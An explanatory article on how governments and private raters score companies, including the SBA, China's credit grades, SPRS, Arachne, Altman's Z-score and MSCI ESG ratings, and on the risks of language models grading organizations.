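# Automated scoring of firms and what it implies for AI systems that judge organizations

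## What a score of a firm is and how it decides market access

A firm score is a number or grade that sums up records about a company for use in a decision. Banks consult such scores before they lend, fund managers before they buy shares, large manufacturers and retailers before they take on a supplier, and government offices when they choose whom to inspect or license. The rater, which issues the score, may be a specialist agency, an ordinary company or a government office. The rated firm is the company it scores. The rated firm can gain or lose market access, meaning its ability to borrow, sell, bid, list shares or hold a licence.

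The US Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that guarantees part of the loans private lenders make to small companies, used a fairly simple version until the end of February 2026. Every application for one of its "7(a) Small" loans, which go up to $350,000, began with a score from FICO, a credit-scoring company. *SBA to Sunset FICO SBSS for Small Loans*, by Detweiler and Verbeck, gives the scale as 0 to 300, and the SBA's lender manual, *SOP 50 10 8* (2025), set the minimum at 165. If a firm scored at least 165, the lender could treat the questions about credit history, business strength and past earnings as settled, though it still had to write a credit memorandum. A firm that scored lower could still borrow, but only through the longer procedure for standard loans or, if its lender had the authority, through a separate express programme.

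### From records to a consequence

Scoring starts with records. FICO's score for the SBA drew on consumer credit bureaus, business credit bureaus, the borrower's accounts and the loan application. Other raters collect court judgments, fines, inspection results, news reports or the firm's own publications.

The rater then has to work out which records belong to which company, a task called entity resolution. Companies share names, change them and trade through subsidiaries, so records are easy to misfile, and a misfiled fine counts against the wrong firm. China gives every business entity a single identifying number and ties its file to that number, as Lin and Milhaupt (2023) describe in *China's Corporate Social Credit System*. Without such a number, a rater has to match records by name and address, and some of the matches will be guesses.

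The rater draws indicators from the matched records. These are the measured items that enter the score, such as late payments or fines. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) is the standard guide to this step. It is meant for rankings of countries, but the arithmetic is the same for companies. Some indicators will be missing for some firms, and the rater must then leave the firm out, estimate the value or use a substitute. Florian Berg, who studies ratings of companies' environmental and social records, explains in MIT Sloan's *Why ESG ratings vary so widely* that if a company does not publish how many women it has in management, raters will use some other measure, which may or may not match the facts.

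Indicators come in different units, so the rater next puts them on a common scale (normalisation) and gives each a weight. The usual way of combining them is a weighted sum,

S = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ,

where each I is a normalised indicator and the weights w add up to 1. The OECD handbook lists several statistical ways of choosing weights and then remarks that, whichever one a rater picks, weights are "essentially value judgements". Equal weights are no escape from this. If two indicators measure nearly the same thing, that thing counts twice.

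Some raters let an analyst override the formula. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* (2009) distinguishes a "credit rating", which is an opinion that places a borrower in one of a set of ranked categories, from a "credit score", which is a measure that comes from a pre-established statistical model with no substantial input from an analyst. Both are firm scores in the sense used above, because a lender can use them in the same ways.

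Whoever uses the score sets the last two steps, the threshold and the consequence. The threshold is the value at which treatment of the firm changes, and the consequence is the change itself. For the SBA, the threshold was 165 and the consequence was more paperwork. The agency chose that number, which the statistics did not dictate, based on the lower end of the risk profile of its existing loans, and reserved the right to change it. Detweiler and Verbeck report that the threshold rose from 140 to 155 in October 2020, and an SBA notice announced the later rise to 165. A company with a score of 160 would have passed in May 2025 and fallen below the threshold in June without having done anything in between.

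### A supplier and three indicators

An invented example shows how much depends on the middle steps. Suppose a manufacturer scores its suppliers from 0 to 100 and lets only those with 65 or more bid for new contracts. It bases the score on the share of deliveries that arrive on time, the current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts) and the number of safety fines in the past three years. One supplier delivers 98% of orders on time, has a current ratio of 1.7 and has had four fines.

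The manufacturer normalises each value by placing it on a scale from 0, for the worst value among its suppliers, to 100, for the best. On-time delivery runs from 80% to 100%, so 98% earns (98 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 0.9, or 90 points. Current ratios run from 0.5 to 2.5, so 1.7 earns 60 points. Fines run from none to five, and fewer is better, so four fines earn (5 − 4) / 5 = 0.2, or 20 points.

| Indicator | Points | Old weight | Contribution | New weight | Contribution |
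|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-time delivery | 90 | 50% | 45 | 40% | 36 |
| Current ratio | 60 | 30% | 18 | 30% | 18 |
| Safety fines | 20 | 20% | 4 | 30% | 6 |
| Score | | | 67 | | 60 |

Under the old weights the supplier may bid. Then the manufacturer, perhaps after an accident elsewhere, shifts ten percentage points of weight from delivery to fines. The supplier's record has not changed, but its score falls to 60 and it may no longer bid. The change in score equals the weight moved times the gap between the two indicators, 0.10 × (20 − 90) = −7. A supplier with equal points on both would have kept its score, so firms with uneven records can lose the most from a change of weights.

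The arithmetic can't show which of the two scores is correct. Four safety fines are a bad sign, and under the old weights good punctuality made up for them. The OECD handbook calls this compensability, and a rater that wants to limit it can multiply the component scores instead of adding them. With the old weights, the weighted geometric mean 90^0.5 × 60^0.3 × 20^0.2 is about 59, so the supplier fails that way too.

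The score can also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's values. Suppose two of the four fines belong to another company with a similar name. With two fines, the supplier earns 60 points on that indicator, and its score under the new weights is 72. Or suppose all four fines are its own, but the manufacturer takes on another supplier that has had ten. The range now runs from zero to ten, so four fines earn 60 points and the score is again 72. The supplier can bid again because a company with a worse record has joined the comparison. The OECD handbook warns of this kind of effect when it says that extreme values can become "unintended benchmarks".

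A change in a rating formula can move money even when the rated companies have not changed what they do. *Do Mutual Funds Respond to Mechanical Changes in ESG Ratings?* examines companies whose environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings rose for purely mechanical reasons. Funds with an ESG mandate became more likely to pick these companies, although funds that already held them did not buy more. Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon (2022), in *Investor Reliance on ESG Ratings and Stock Price Performance*, studied a change in the method used by the rater Sustainalytics. Share prices temporarily moved by about 1% a month for a typical-sized change in rating, mostly because private investors took the new ratings at face value. They found no similar response among mutual funds, so the two studies disagree on who reacts.

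### Designations, audits, certificates and compliance checks

Several other kinds of judgment also affect which markets a firm can enter. They are easily confused with scores, partly because their results often become indicators in a score.

A designation is a decision to put a firm on a list, which has set consequences and does not require a score. Chinese authorities keep a blacklist of companies that have failed to satisfy court judgments. According to Lin and Milhaupt, blacklisted companies face restrictions on government approvals, more frequent inspections, and bans on obtaining credit or issuing stock. An otherwise spotless record does not take a firm off the list. The listing also lowers the firm's score in the local government's system.

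An audit is an examination of evidence by a party meant to be independent of the firm examined, such as an outside company that a clothing retailer sends to inspect a supplier's factory. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, defines audits more broadly. Under its definition, someone must only gather relevant information and evaluate it objectively against requirements set beforehand, so a company's internal audits qualify. The vocabulary also classifies such work by who does it, and would class the factory visit as a second-party activity because the inspectors, though independent of the factory, act for a buyer with an interest in using what the factory makes. An audit produces findings and the evidence behind them, and much of that is lost if somebody later reduces it to a grade.

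A certificate is a statement that a firm meets a published standard, made by a third party that is independent of the firm and has no interest in it as a user. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) lists ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management systems, among the best-known examples. Two factories certified to ISO 14001 may pollute very different amounts, because the certificate covers the management system and has no grades.

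A compliance check is a single yes-or-no test. The SBA used one alongside its score. A business could not get a new SBA-backed loan, even with the maximum score of 300, if a required payment on an earlier one had gone unpaid for more than 29 days.

The agency's next step suggests that a check and a score are less distinct than they look. The SBA's *Sunset of SBSS Score for 7(a) Small Loans* (2026) ended the FICO screening from 1 March and told lenders to rely on ordinary credit analysis. It also required the applicant's operating cash flow to be at least 1.10 times its debt payments. A firm that falls short goes to the standard procedure or the express programme, as a firm with a score of 164 used to. The agency therefore replaced a threshold on a composite score with a threshold on a single ratio, which any borrower with a set of accounts can work out. Lenders may still use their own scoring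 models if they record the result and the range they accept.

### Credit, ESG, supplier risk and compliance

Four kinds of firm score matter most for market access. Lenders and bond investors use credit scores and ratings, and a firm with a bad one may be refused a loan, pay a higher interest rate or, as with the SBA, wait longer.

ESG ratings grade a firm's environmental, social and governance record or risks. Banks, insurers and investment funds use them, and a firm with a bad rating can lose shareholders. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* finds that downgrades by the rater MSCI substantially reduce a company's ownership by US funds with an ESG mandate, though slowly, over as long as two years. Of the five major ratings the study compared, only MSCI's explained what those funds held, so a bad rating from a rater that investors don't follow may have little effect. The European Union's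 *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) governs ESG ratings. It distinguishes opinions that involve an analyst from scores that come from a model alone, much as the older credit law does, but it covers both. It applies from 2 July 2026, according to Matheson's *ESG Ratings Regulation*.

Supplier-risk scores rate how likely a supplier is to fail, suffer a data breach or break rules. Large buyers use them to decide which suppliers to invite to bid, so a supplier with a bad score loses the chance to win the contract. Government compliance scores guide inspectors and public purchasers. The largest example is China's public credit evaluation of companies. A firm with a low compliance score is supervised more closely and is less likely to get public contracts and finance.

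### What a language model adds

A language model is a program that continues text. Its makers train it on a very large body of writing by having it predict the next word, or piece of a word, and adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Further training makes it follow instructions and answer questions. The user supplies a text, such as a question with a two-hundred-page report attached, and the model produces a reply piece by piece, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Nobody has to write rules about fines or cash flow into it. If developers connect it to software that lets it search a database, send a message or place an order, people call it an agent.

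An AI judge is an AI system that reads records about an organization and returns a finding, grade or decision. These jobs carry very different risks and correspond roughly to the early, middle and late steps of scoring.

The least ambitious job is extracting facts, such as the number of accidents listed in a company's annual report. *ESG-Bench* (2026) tests this skill on long sustainability reports. It targets hallucination, in which a language model produces fluent statements that have no basis in the document. One cause it identifies is that a model may rely on what it learned in training even where the report gives a different figure. Such errors can do real damage, but a person can catch them by checking the report.

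No such page exists once the model assigns a grade. *ESGLens* (2026) combines the analysis of ESG reports with score prediction, and in *AutoMARS* (2026) several language-model agents assess supply-chain risk together. *AutoMARS* reasonably argues for automation on the grounds that experts cannot cover many regions and fast-changing sources. But if the model converts documents directly into a grade, there may be no stated weights, and nobody can redo the calculation in the table above to see what changed the result. It is also unclear how the European scheme would classify such a grade. It looks like a "score" because no analyst is involved, but what the customer receives may read like an opinion.

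In practice, systems that extract information about firms also grade them to some degree. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) catalogues company agents, including one that puts suppliers' bids into a common format and highlights the risks in each. Choosing which risks to highlight is already a judgment about the supplier. The agent is described as automating more than 80% of the work of bid analysis.

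The third job is acting on the grade. In *Flowr* (2026), a system for supermarket chains, an agent compares alternative suppliers on quality history, delivery reliability and price, then drafts a purchase order for a person to review and approve. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Systems like these normally operate with approval rules, cost databases and required human sign-off. The protection this gives depends on whether the person signing off has the time and information to disagree, which is far from certain when an agent handles thousands of suppliers. Without a working check, a supplier loses an order because of a mistake that nobody has reviewed.

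The same problems can arise whether a formula or a language model produces the score. Gaming means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure. Our supplier would be gaming its score if it persuaded customers to accept later delivery dates so that more of its deliveries counted as "on time". Opacity means that rated firms or users cannot learn how a score arose. Capture means that an interest other than the score's stated purpose controls its criteria or results. Contestability is a rated firm's practical ability to learn of, challenge and correct a score. For our supplier, that would mean finding out that two of the fines belong to someone else and getting them removed before the bidding closes.

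## Scores issued by governments

Governments score companies mainly to decide whom to inspect, whom to buy from and whose applications to process quickly. In China's corporate social credit system, the best-known example, companies have several grades from different regulators and may also appear on official lists. Many people abroad believe that the system gives every firm one national score, but no company in China has a unified total score or rating, according to a guide by the law firm CMS that covers developments up to April 2026. CMS expects the authorities to create one. More than 40 authorities and organizations help develop the rules, which partly explains why the grades don't form a single scale.

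### Sector ratings, redlists and blacklists

A sector rating grades a company's conduct in one field. The tax authorities use five grades (A, B, M, C and D), while customs sorts companies into three classes. In 2026 the tax authorities rated 54.7 million businesses and gave 14.4% of them an A, according to the news portal 中国网's *国家税务总局：2026年经营主体纳税缴费信用向好* (2026). Other ratings cover much narrower fields. A draft by the Beijing government (北京市政府), *信用评价标准（行业指标）（2025年）（征求意见稿）* (2025), covers mining, surveying and the prevention of geological hazards. A surveying firm would lose 50 points under the draft each time it stopped meeting the conditions of its licence, and 100 if it then missed the deadline to fix this.

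The lists work separately from the ratings. A company on a "redlist" may get faster approvals and easier access to loans and land. A company on a "blacklist" may be unable to bid for government contracts, on top of the restrictions on approvals and credit described earlier. Another list covers companies to watch closely. CMS sorts blacklistings into three levels by how serious the misconduct was. The authorities publish the worst for one to three years and the middle level for three months to a year. They usually don't publish the mildest.

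Good conduct in one field doesn't cancel a blacklisting in another. If customs blacklists a company that the tax authority has redlisted, the company loses its place on the tax redlist.

The central government tries to limit these practices with two national documents: a catalogue of the information that may go into a credit record and a list of the penalties that may follow. The April 2026 versions contain 13 categories of information and 14 penalties, according to gmt8press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026).

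A general score that combines fines, blacklistings, sector ratings and other records comes closest to the single score that many people believe exists. In August 2025 it was still regional. In *Comprehensive Score*, Zumholz (2025) counted at least 16 provincial or municipal systems, few of which regularly published their results. He notes that a low score does not directly trigger penalties, but that authorities and banks use it as a sign of risk.

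An exporter in Zhejiang province might therefore have a B for tax, be in the middle customs class, have 830 points from the province and not be on any list. None of these is its "social credit score", and one rating can rise while another falls.

### Zhejiang's 1,000 points

Zhejiang, a wealthy coastal province, was ahead of the rest of China in building a general score for companies. By June 2021 it had assessed 3 million businesses. Lin and Milhaupt describe the model in the province's 2020 guidelines, under which a company can get up to 1,000 points across five categories.

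| Category | Maximum points | What changes the score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Data | 80 | Deductions if directors, controllers or other key people have committed serious offences or ignored a court judgment |
| Finance and Taxation | 195 | Deductions for unpaid debts, taxes or social insurance |
| Governance | 90 | Deductions for accidents and poor inspection results on product quality, safety or the environment |
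| Compliance | 450 | Deductions for official penalties, crimes and other enforcement actions |
| Social Responsibility | 185 | Additions for government awards, redlistings, donations and volunteer work |

A firm with 850 points or more is rated "excellent", 800 to 849 "good", 750 to 799 "average", 700 to 749 "fair", and below 700 "poor".

In the first four categories, a company starts with a base score and loses points for misconduct, but in the last, Social Responsibility, which has a weight of 18.5%, it starts at zero. A company that has never broken a rule but has won no awards and made no donations therefore scores 1,000 − 185 = 815 points, which is rated "good". To be rated "excellent", it needs another 35 points, which it can get only from awards, redlistings and charity.

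The reverse is also possible on paper. A company with all 185 of these points could lose 150 for fines and unpaid taxes and still have 850. The OECD handbook calls this compensability, and here it means that official approval can make up for breaking the law. Lin and Milhaupt found that politically connected firms also got their higher scores through this category of points.

On 1 July 2021, Zhejiang province showed scores for all 531 companies headquartered there and listed on China's domestic stock exchanges. The scores ranged from 541 to 935, with an average of 864, and no company had a perfect score. The province rated 74.2% of the companies "excellent" and about 90% "excellent" or "good". About 2%, or ten or eleven companies, were "fair" or "poor". Most companies scored close to the maximum in the first four categories, so Social Responsibility accounted for much of the difference between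 them.

A score that puts three-quarters of companies in the top grade does little to help anyone choose among them. It may still help an inspector, because Zhejiang used the grades to step up supervision of "fair" and "poor" firms, and for that purpose only the low grades have to be accurate. It is hard to tell whether they were. Lin and Milhaupt suggest that the high scores may reflect good companies in a developed region or poor data, and we can't tell which from the distribution alone. Listed companies are also a tiny and unusual part of the 3 million. They have lawyers, auditors and staff whose job is to file things on time, so a small workshop could easily do worse.

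### A national standard and a national plan

The central government has since tried to make the general score uniform. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration issued a national standard, GB/T 45255-2025, *公共信用综合评价规范* (2025), or "Specifications for comprehensive evaluation of public credit", which took effect on 1 June 2025. The "T" in its number means that it is recommended rather than compulsory.

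The standard covers eight areas: court sanctions, dealings with regulators, contracts and promises, management, innovation, official rewards, official penalties, and complaints or bad publicity that an authority has confirmed. It also sets how long most records count. A regulator's decision to close a company or revoke its licence counts for three years, and an ordinary fine counts for one year. A penalty under the simplified procedure for minor cases does not count.

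Some of the indicators have little to do with obeying the law, such as a company's capital, workforce size, age and patents. The credit records of its directors and branches also count. Two companies with identical compliance records could therefore get different scores because one is older or has more patents. The standard contains no weights, so it is impossible to work out how much the scores would differ. Raters are supposed to set the weights using statistical methods and sample data, and to check that the model identifies risk well. But the standard doesn't name the event the model should predict, such as a bankruptcy or a later offence, so it is unclear how raters should judge the model's accuracy.

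The company receives a grade from A to D, with plus and minus signs subdividing A, B and C, for nine grades in all. An A means that the rater found no negative records, or only a few minor ones, and that the company's record is otherwise good. A B allows a small number of negative records if none is fairly serious. A C means that there is a fairly serious record or a large number of lesser ones. A D restates an official designation as a score, since it means that the company was on an official list of seriously untrustworthy entities during the period. This partly closes the gap in Zhejiang's scoring method, because awards and donations can't raise a firm above a D while it is on the list.

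In March 2026 the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the broader *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026). It puts the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, in charge of the general evaluation and leaves sector ratings to the ministries and regulators responsible for each sector. All of these bodies should normally use grades A to D. They must publish their rules and evaluate each company they cover at least once a year.

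The plan also links the two kinds of rating. Each sector regulator must include the general grade among its indicators, but may choose how much weight to give it. A company with a D in the general evaluation cannot have an A in a sector rating. For example, a food company on a national blacklist for not paying its workers could not get an A for food safety, however clean its factories were. This makes the food-safety grade less informative about food safety, though it may be a sensible way to discourage serious offences.

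Linking the grades in this way can also count the same record more than once. A fine for pollution may lower a company's environmental rating directly, and again through the general grade that now forms part of that rating. The link could also create a loop, because the national standard uses being on the list of grade-A taxpayers as one of the indicators for the general evaluation. If the tax authority adds the general grade to its own rating, as the plan requires of sector regulators, a company's tax grade will affect its general grade, which will affect its next tax grade. How much this matters would depend on the weights.

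The plan distinguishes public credit evaluation, which reflects how well a company follows laws and rules, from market-based evaluation by credit agencies and trade associations, which reflects the risk that it will default. The State Council nonetheless wants the two to merge in practice, with credit agencies including the public grades in their ratings, banks using them to decide on loans and interest rates, and online platforms sending more customers to trustworthy sellers. Businesses may choose whether to use the grades and are responsible for how they use them.

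The case for using compliance grades in lending is that many small firms have little credit history, and a record of paying taxes on time may be better than nothing. Lin and Milhaupt's results offer some support, because heavily indebted companies in Zhejiang had lower scores. But they found no link between scores and profitability, and a company can be late with its annual report without being any less able to repay a loan. If banks treat a compliance grade as a measure of default risk, some safe borrowers will pay more for loans than they should.

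The plan is also meant to stop local governments from inventing ratings. A local government should normally not rate firms in a sector for which the responsible ministry has no national rules. If it insists, it must first get the ministry to approve its rules. Ministries have until the end of 2026 to find and remove local schemes that ignore national rules. The plan also forbids using credit evaluation to keep outside firms out of a local market, which suggests that the central government considers this a real danger.

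Local governments have begun to adapt. Chongqing, a municipality of provincial rank, announced rules in November 2026 that cover companies, individuals, public institutions and government departments. For companies, it will apply only the national rules, according to *全国首部！《重庆市公共信用评价管理办法》明年1月起施行 覆盖六类主体* (2026), from the local news site 华龙网. From 1 January 2027, an A grade will bring simpler paperwork and fewer inspections, and a low grade will bring more inspections.

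The belief that companies have a single national score has been wrong so far, but it may become partly right. If the plan works, every company the commission evaluates will have a general grade made under national rules, and it will keep its sector grades, its place on any lists and its commercial ratings.

### The US Defense Department's supplier score

The Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS) scores companies that have had a contract with the US Defense Department, or a relevant performance record, in the past three years. It estimates the risk that a supplier will fail to do what its contract requires, which is a narrower purpose than that of China's general evaluation. Its method is also public in much greater detail than China's. The *SPRS Evaluation Criteria Manual* (2024), published by the US Navy logistics centre NSLC Portsmouth, contains the points, the formulas and worked examples.

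The score is the sum of ten factors. A supplier can only lose points on four of them, and a supplier with a clean record keeps all 220 points: 100 for having no reports of suspected counterfeit parts, 60 for no official requests to correct a fault, 50 for a clean integrity record and 10 for no other alerts about its products. Quality and delivery can each add as many as 100 points. The remaining four are evaluations of past contracts, surveys of the supplier's capability, assessments of its programmes and its plans for correcting faults. These can raise or lower the score, usually by much less.

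The delivery factor combines punctuality with the length of delays:

Delivery = 0.6 × (percentage on time) + 0.4 × (100 − average days late).

In the US Defense Department's Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), a company that delivers half its orders on time, and is ten days late on average across all of them, gets 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 90 = 66 points for delivery. The quality score also depends on other companies, because SPRS ranks suppliers of the same kind of product and gives 100 points to the top third, 50 to the middle third and 0 to the bottom third. It then averages the results across the products a company supplies, giving more weight to those with more quality records.

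Most records lose influence steadily as they age. Each of these has a weight of (1,095 − age in days) / 1,095, so a 200-day-old report has a weight of about 0.82, and a record no longer counts after three years.

SPRS also adjusts for size. For most factors, it divides the points gained or lost by a "scaling factor", which is the number of kinds of product or service in each of a company's contracts, added together. Without this, a large supplier would look bad because it makes more deliveries and has more chances to get something wrong. But the correction is strong. In one of the manual's examples, a company has four reports of suspected counterfeit parts, worth 93.57 points after the adjustment for age. Its scaling factor is 10, so it loses only 9.36 points and keeps 90.64 of its 100. A small company with the same four reports and a scaling factor of 1 would keep 6.43. If the large company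 really does ten times as much business, the scores fairly compare the two companies' rates of failure. But a buyer who wants to know whether a company has repeatedly supplied suspect parts would learn more from the four reports than from the score of 90.64.

Contracting officers also see a colour based on each supplier's rank. The top 5% of suppliers are blue, the next 10% purple, the middle 70% green, the next 10% yellow and the bottom 5% red. Because SPRS recalculates the ranking every day, a company's colour can change while its own score stays the same, and some suppliers will be red even if all of them improve. An officer therefore can't infer from a red rating how likely a supplier is to fail, only that most others have better scores, whereas a D in China's system refers to a specific event.

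Suppliers without performance records get no numerical score. They appear as green with an asterisk if they have a contract and black if they don't. Companies that the government has excluded from selling to it appear as grey, so here too a designation overrides the score.

Under the Defense Department's procurement rules, *Subpart 204.76*, a human contracting officer makes the award decision and must consider the supplier's risk score if one is available, but has discretion over how to use it. The officer must not favor or penalize a company for lacking a score. The notice to bidders, *252.204-7024 Notice on the Use of the Supplier Performance Risk System* (2023), adds that the officer may consider any other relevant information and that bidders can see only their own assessments. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026) describes the department's part-by-part reissue of its procurement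 rules, effective 1 February 2026, which may change the wording and numbering of these provisions.

The supplier risk score is separate from the cybersecurity self-assessment that contractors used to post in the same system. JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* explains that the department has deleted the clause requiring the self-assessment and now handles cybersecurity under a different programme.

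### The European Commission's Arachne

Arachne is a tool for finding fraud, conflicts of interest and irregularities in projects funded by the European Union. The European Commission built it and offers it free to the national authorities that distribute the money. Those authorities upload data on projects, grant recipients, contracts and contractors. Arachne combines this data with commercial databases that cover company owners and managers, sanctions and bad publicity.

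Arachne calculates more than a hundred risk indicators. One measures how few companies bid for a contract, and others are based on links between a grant recipient and the contractors it pays. Arachne scores projects and contracts as well as companies. A high score means high risk, whereas in SPRS a high score is good.

Many of these indicators point to things that are suspicious but legal. Two companies may share a director because one family owns both, and a contract may attract a single bid because only one firm in the region does that kind of work. The Commission therefore treats the results as alerts, not proof of fraud. Officials have to look into a case themselves, and a high score does not automatically exclude a company from funding.

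| | China's general evaluation | SPRS | Arachne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Court, regulatory and business records | Defence contract, delivery and quality records | Data on EU-funded projects, company ownership, sanctions and publicity |
| Output | A grade from A to D | A number and a colour | Risk scores for projects, contracts and companies |
| Who sees it | Government bodies and the company; others if it is published or the company consents | Defence buyers; each supplier sees its own | National funding authorities and the Commission |
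| Must a human decide? | Not always: a D rules out a sector A | Yes, the contracting officer | Yes, officials must check the alert |

The difference shown in the last row affects how much harm a mistake does. If an American supplier's score is wrong, the contracting officer can give it little weight. A false alert in Arachne should lead to a check that clears the company, though the check takes time and may hold up a payment. In China, a company that gets a D because of someone else's blacklisting can't get an A in any sector rating until an authority corrects the record, even if the official who rates it can see that something is wrong.

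## Scores sold by private raters

Banks, investors and large buyers also pay private companies for scores. A private rater can't fine a company or revoke its licence, so its scores matter only as far as its customers act on them.

### Credit: a committee, a formula and a payment record

S&P Global Ratings, Moody's and Fitch, the three largest credit rating agencies, mostly grade governments and large companies that issue bonds. An analyst studies the borrower's accounts, market and debts, usually meets its managers, and recommends a grade under the agency's published criteria. A committee then discusses the case and votes. S&P's grades run from AAA to D, which means the borrower has defaulted. Many funds are not allowed to hold bonds rated below BBB−. The borrower usually pays for the rating.

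A committee can consider things that standard formulas leave out, such as a pending lawsuit or the chance that a parent company would rescue its subsidiary. But an outsider with the same accounts can't recompute the result, and the work is far too expensive for a plumbing firm that wants to borrow $50,000.

A statistical score is cheap and anyone with the inputs can check it. The best-known example is the Z-score, which the finance professor Edward Altman published in 1968. He took 33 American manufacturers that had gone bankrupt and 33 similar ones that had not, and looked for the combination of financial ratios that best separated the two groups. The result, with rounded weights, was

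Z = 1.2X₁ + 1.4X₂ + 3.3X₃ + 0.6X₄ + 1.0X₅.

The table applies the formula to an invented manufacturer with assets of $100 million.

| Ratio | Figures ($ million) | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁: working capital / total assets | 10 / 100 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| X₂: retained earnings / total assets | 20 / 100 | 0.20 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| X₃: earnings before interest and tax / total assets | 8 / 100 | 0.08 | 3.3 | 0.26 |
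| X₄: market value of shares / total liabilities | 45 / 60 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| X₅: sales / total assets | 110 / 100 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| Z | | | | 2.21 |

Altman treated a score above 2.99 as safe and one below 1.81 as a sign of likely bankruptcy. This firm falls in the grey area. If its operating profit disappeared and its share price halved, X₃ would contribute nothing and X₄ only about 0.23, so Z would fall to about 1.7.

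The OECD handbook calls weights value judgements, but Altman could derive his from data on which companies had failed. Those weights still don't suit every company. Half of our manufacturer's score comes from its ratio of sales to total assets. An electricity company needs a lot of equipment for each dollar of sales, so it would score badly on that ratio even if it was financially sound. Altman later published a version without that ratio for use outside manufacturing.

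One year before bankruptcy, the formula correctly classified 95% of the companies, but he had used the same companies to set its weights. Two years before bankruptcy, it identified only 72% of the failures. Half of his sample had gone bankrupt, whereas only a small share of companies do in an ordinary year, so a lender that used the formula on all its customers would get a much higher proportion of false alarms.

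PAYDEX, a score from the business data company Dun & Bradstreet, summarises how promptly a company has paid its suppliers, on a scale from 1 to 100. It doesn't use the company's accounts. Paying on the due date earns 80, paying 30 days late earns 50 and paying 60 days late earns 40. Only companies that pay early score above 80. The score is an average weighted by dollars, so larger bills count for more. If a company pays a $90,000 bill on time and a $10,000 bill 60 days late, its score is roughly 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76. If it pays the small bill on time and the large one 60 days late, its score is about 44.

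Dun & Bradstreet can count only the bills that suppliers report to it. A low score is also ambiguous, since some companies pay late because they are short of cash and others because their suppliers depend on them too much to complain. The latter may be very safe borrowers.

### ESG: from disclosed and estimated data to a letter

ESG raters have no event like bankruptcy to derive their weights from, so they rely more on judgement about what matters. MSCI, which also publishes stock market indexes, gives companies one of seven grades from AAA to CCC. The grade measures risk to the company, not the company's effect on the world. MSCI (2026) defines the relevant issues as those that "may result in financial losses or benefits to the company". Clarity AI (2026), a competing rater, also scores financially material risks and opportunities, from 1 to 100.

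MSCI's *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024) explains how its calculation counts harm to other people, but as a sign of risk to the company being rated. MSCI revised its model in March 2026, but the changes it lists leave the basic structure in place.

MSCI first chooses two to seven environmental and social issues for each of 163 sub-industries. It looks for issues where an industry does unusually great harm. To assess health and safety, for example, it compares death rates, which are 0.45 per 1,000 employees in underground coal mines and 0.13 in surface mines. It can also add an issue for a single company, and had done so for about 21% of companies by March 2024. Disney is in the film and entertainment industry, but MSCI also assesses labour standards in its supply chain because Disney is one of the world's largest toy makers.

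Each of these issues usually makes up 5% to 30% of the rating. If an industry contributes heavily to a problem and the risk may materialise within two years, the issue gets three times the weight of a minor one that may take five years or more. Governance, which includes the board, executive pay and business ethics, counts for at least 33% in every industry.

The company then gets two scores from 0 to 10 on each environmental or social issue that involves a risk. "Exposure" measures how much risk its lines of business and locations create, and "management" measures how well it deals with that risk. MSCI combines them as

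issue score = 7 − (exposure − management),

counting any exposure below 2 as 2 and keeping the result between 0 and 10.

An example in a February presentation by MSCI (2026) fits this formula. It shows how an American consumer electronics company might score on privacy and data security. The company gets 10 on eight indicators, such as staff training, and 5 on two others, including its measures to address data breaches. The weighted average is about 9.0. MSCI deducts 1.3 for controversies, which leaves 7.7 for management. The company's exposure is 8.5, so its issue score is 7 − (8.5 − 7.7) = 6.2.

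A company with almost no exposure and no management of the issue would score 7 − 2 = 5. The electronics company would need a management score of 6.5 to match that. A company with the maximum exposure of 10 can't score above 7, however well it manages the issue. These features are reasonable in a measure of remaining risk but would be strange in a measure of effort or virtue.

#### Missing data

Companies often don't publish the figures MSCI wants. This affects the exposure score less because it mostly uses ordinary financial disclosures, such as sales by region. Exposure accounts for half of what the environmental and social issues contribute to the rating, so MSCI can work out a large part of the rating for a company that has never published a sustainability report.

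For management, MSCI sometimes fills gaps with estimates from industry averages or from the company's other disclosures. In other cases it gives a fixed score. A company that doesn't publish its injury or death rates gets 3 out of 10 for its performance on them. MSCI reasonably wants to avoid penalising small companies too harshly for disclosing little, but a company whose record would earn a 1 gets a higher score by not publishing it. MSCI is stricter on governance policies. If a company doesn't say whether it can reclaim bonuses from its executives, MSCI assumes that it can't.

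MSCI also sells "indicative" scores, which it calculates from a company's sector, location and revenue and the ratings of similar companies. These scores take no account of anything else about the company, so two chemical manufacturers with the same revenue and location would get the same score even if one had poisoned a river. Such a score may be useful to a bank that needs a rough figure for thousands of unrated borrowers, but it would be a mistake to read it as a finding about any one of them.

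Other raters use only what companies disclose. ISS's *E&S Disclosure QualityScore Methodology and Research Process* (2026), for example, excludes estimates. This avoids invented figures, but a company's score depends heavily on how much it publishes.

#### The grade within an industry

MSCI takes a weighted average of a company's issue scores and governance score, then rescales it against the company's industry. Suppose a company averages 5.5. If the benchmark scores in its industry run from 3 to 7, a linear rescaling gives 10 × (5.5 − 3) / (7 − 3) = 6.25, which is an A. If they run from 4.5 to 7.5, the same company gets 3.33, which is a BB. An oil company can therefore have a better grade than a software company that pollutes far less. A fund that buys only companies rated AA or higher will own the companies MSCI considers best at managing risk in each industry, which may include heavy polluters.

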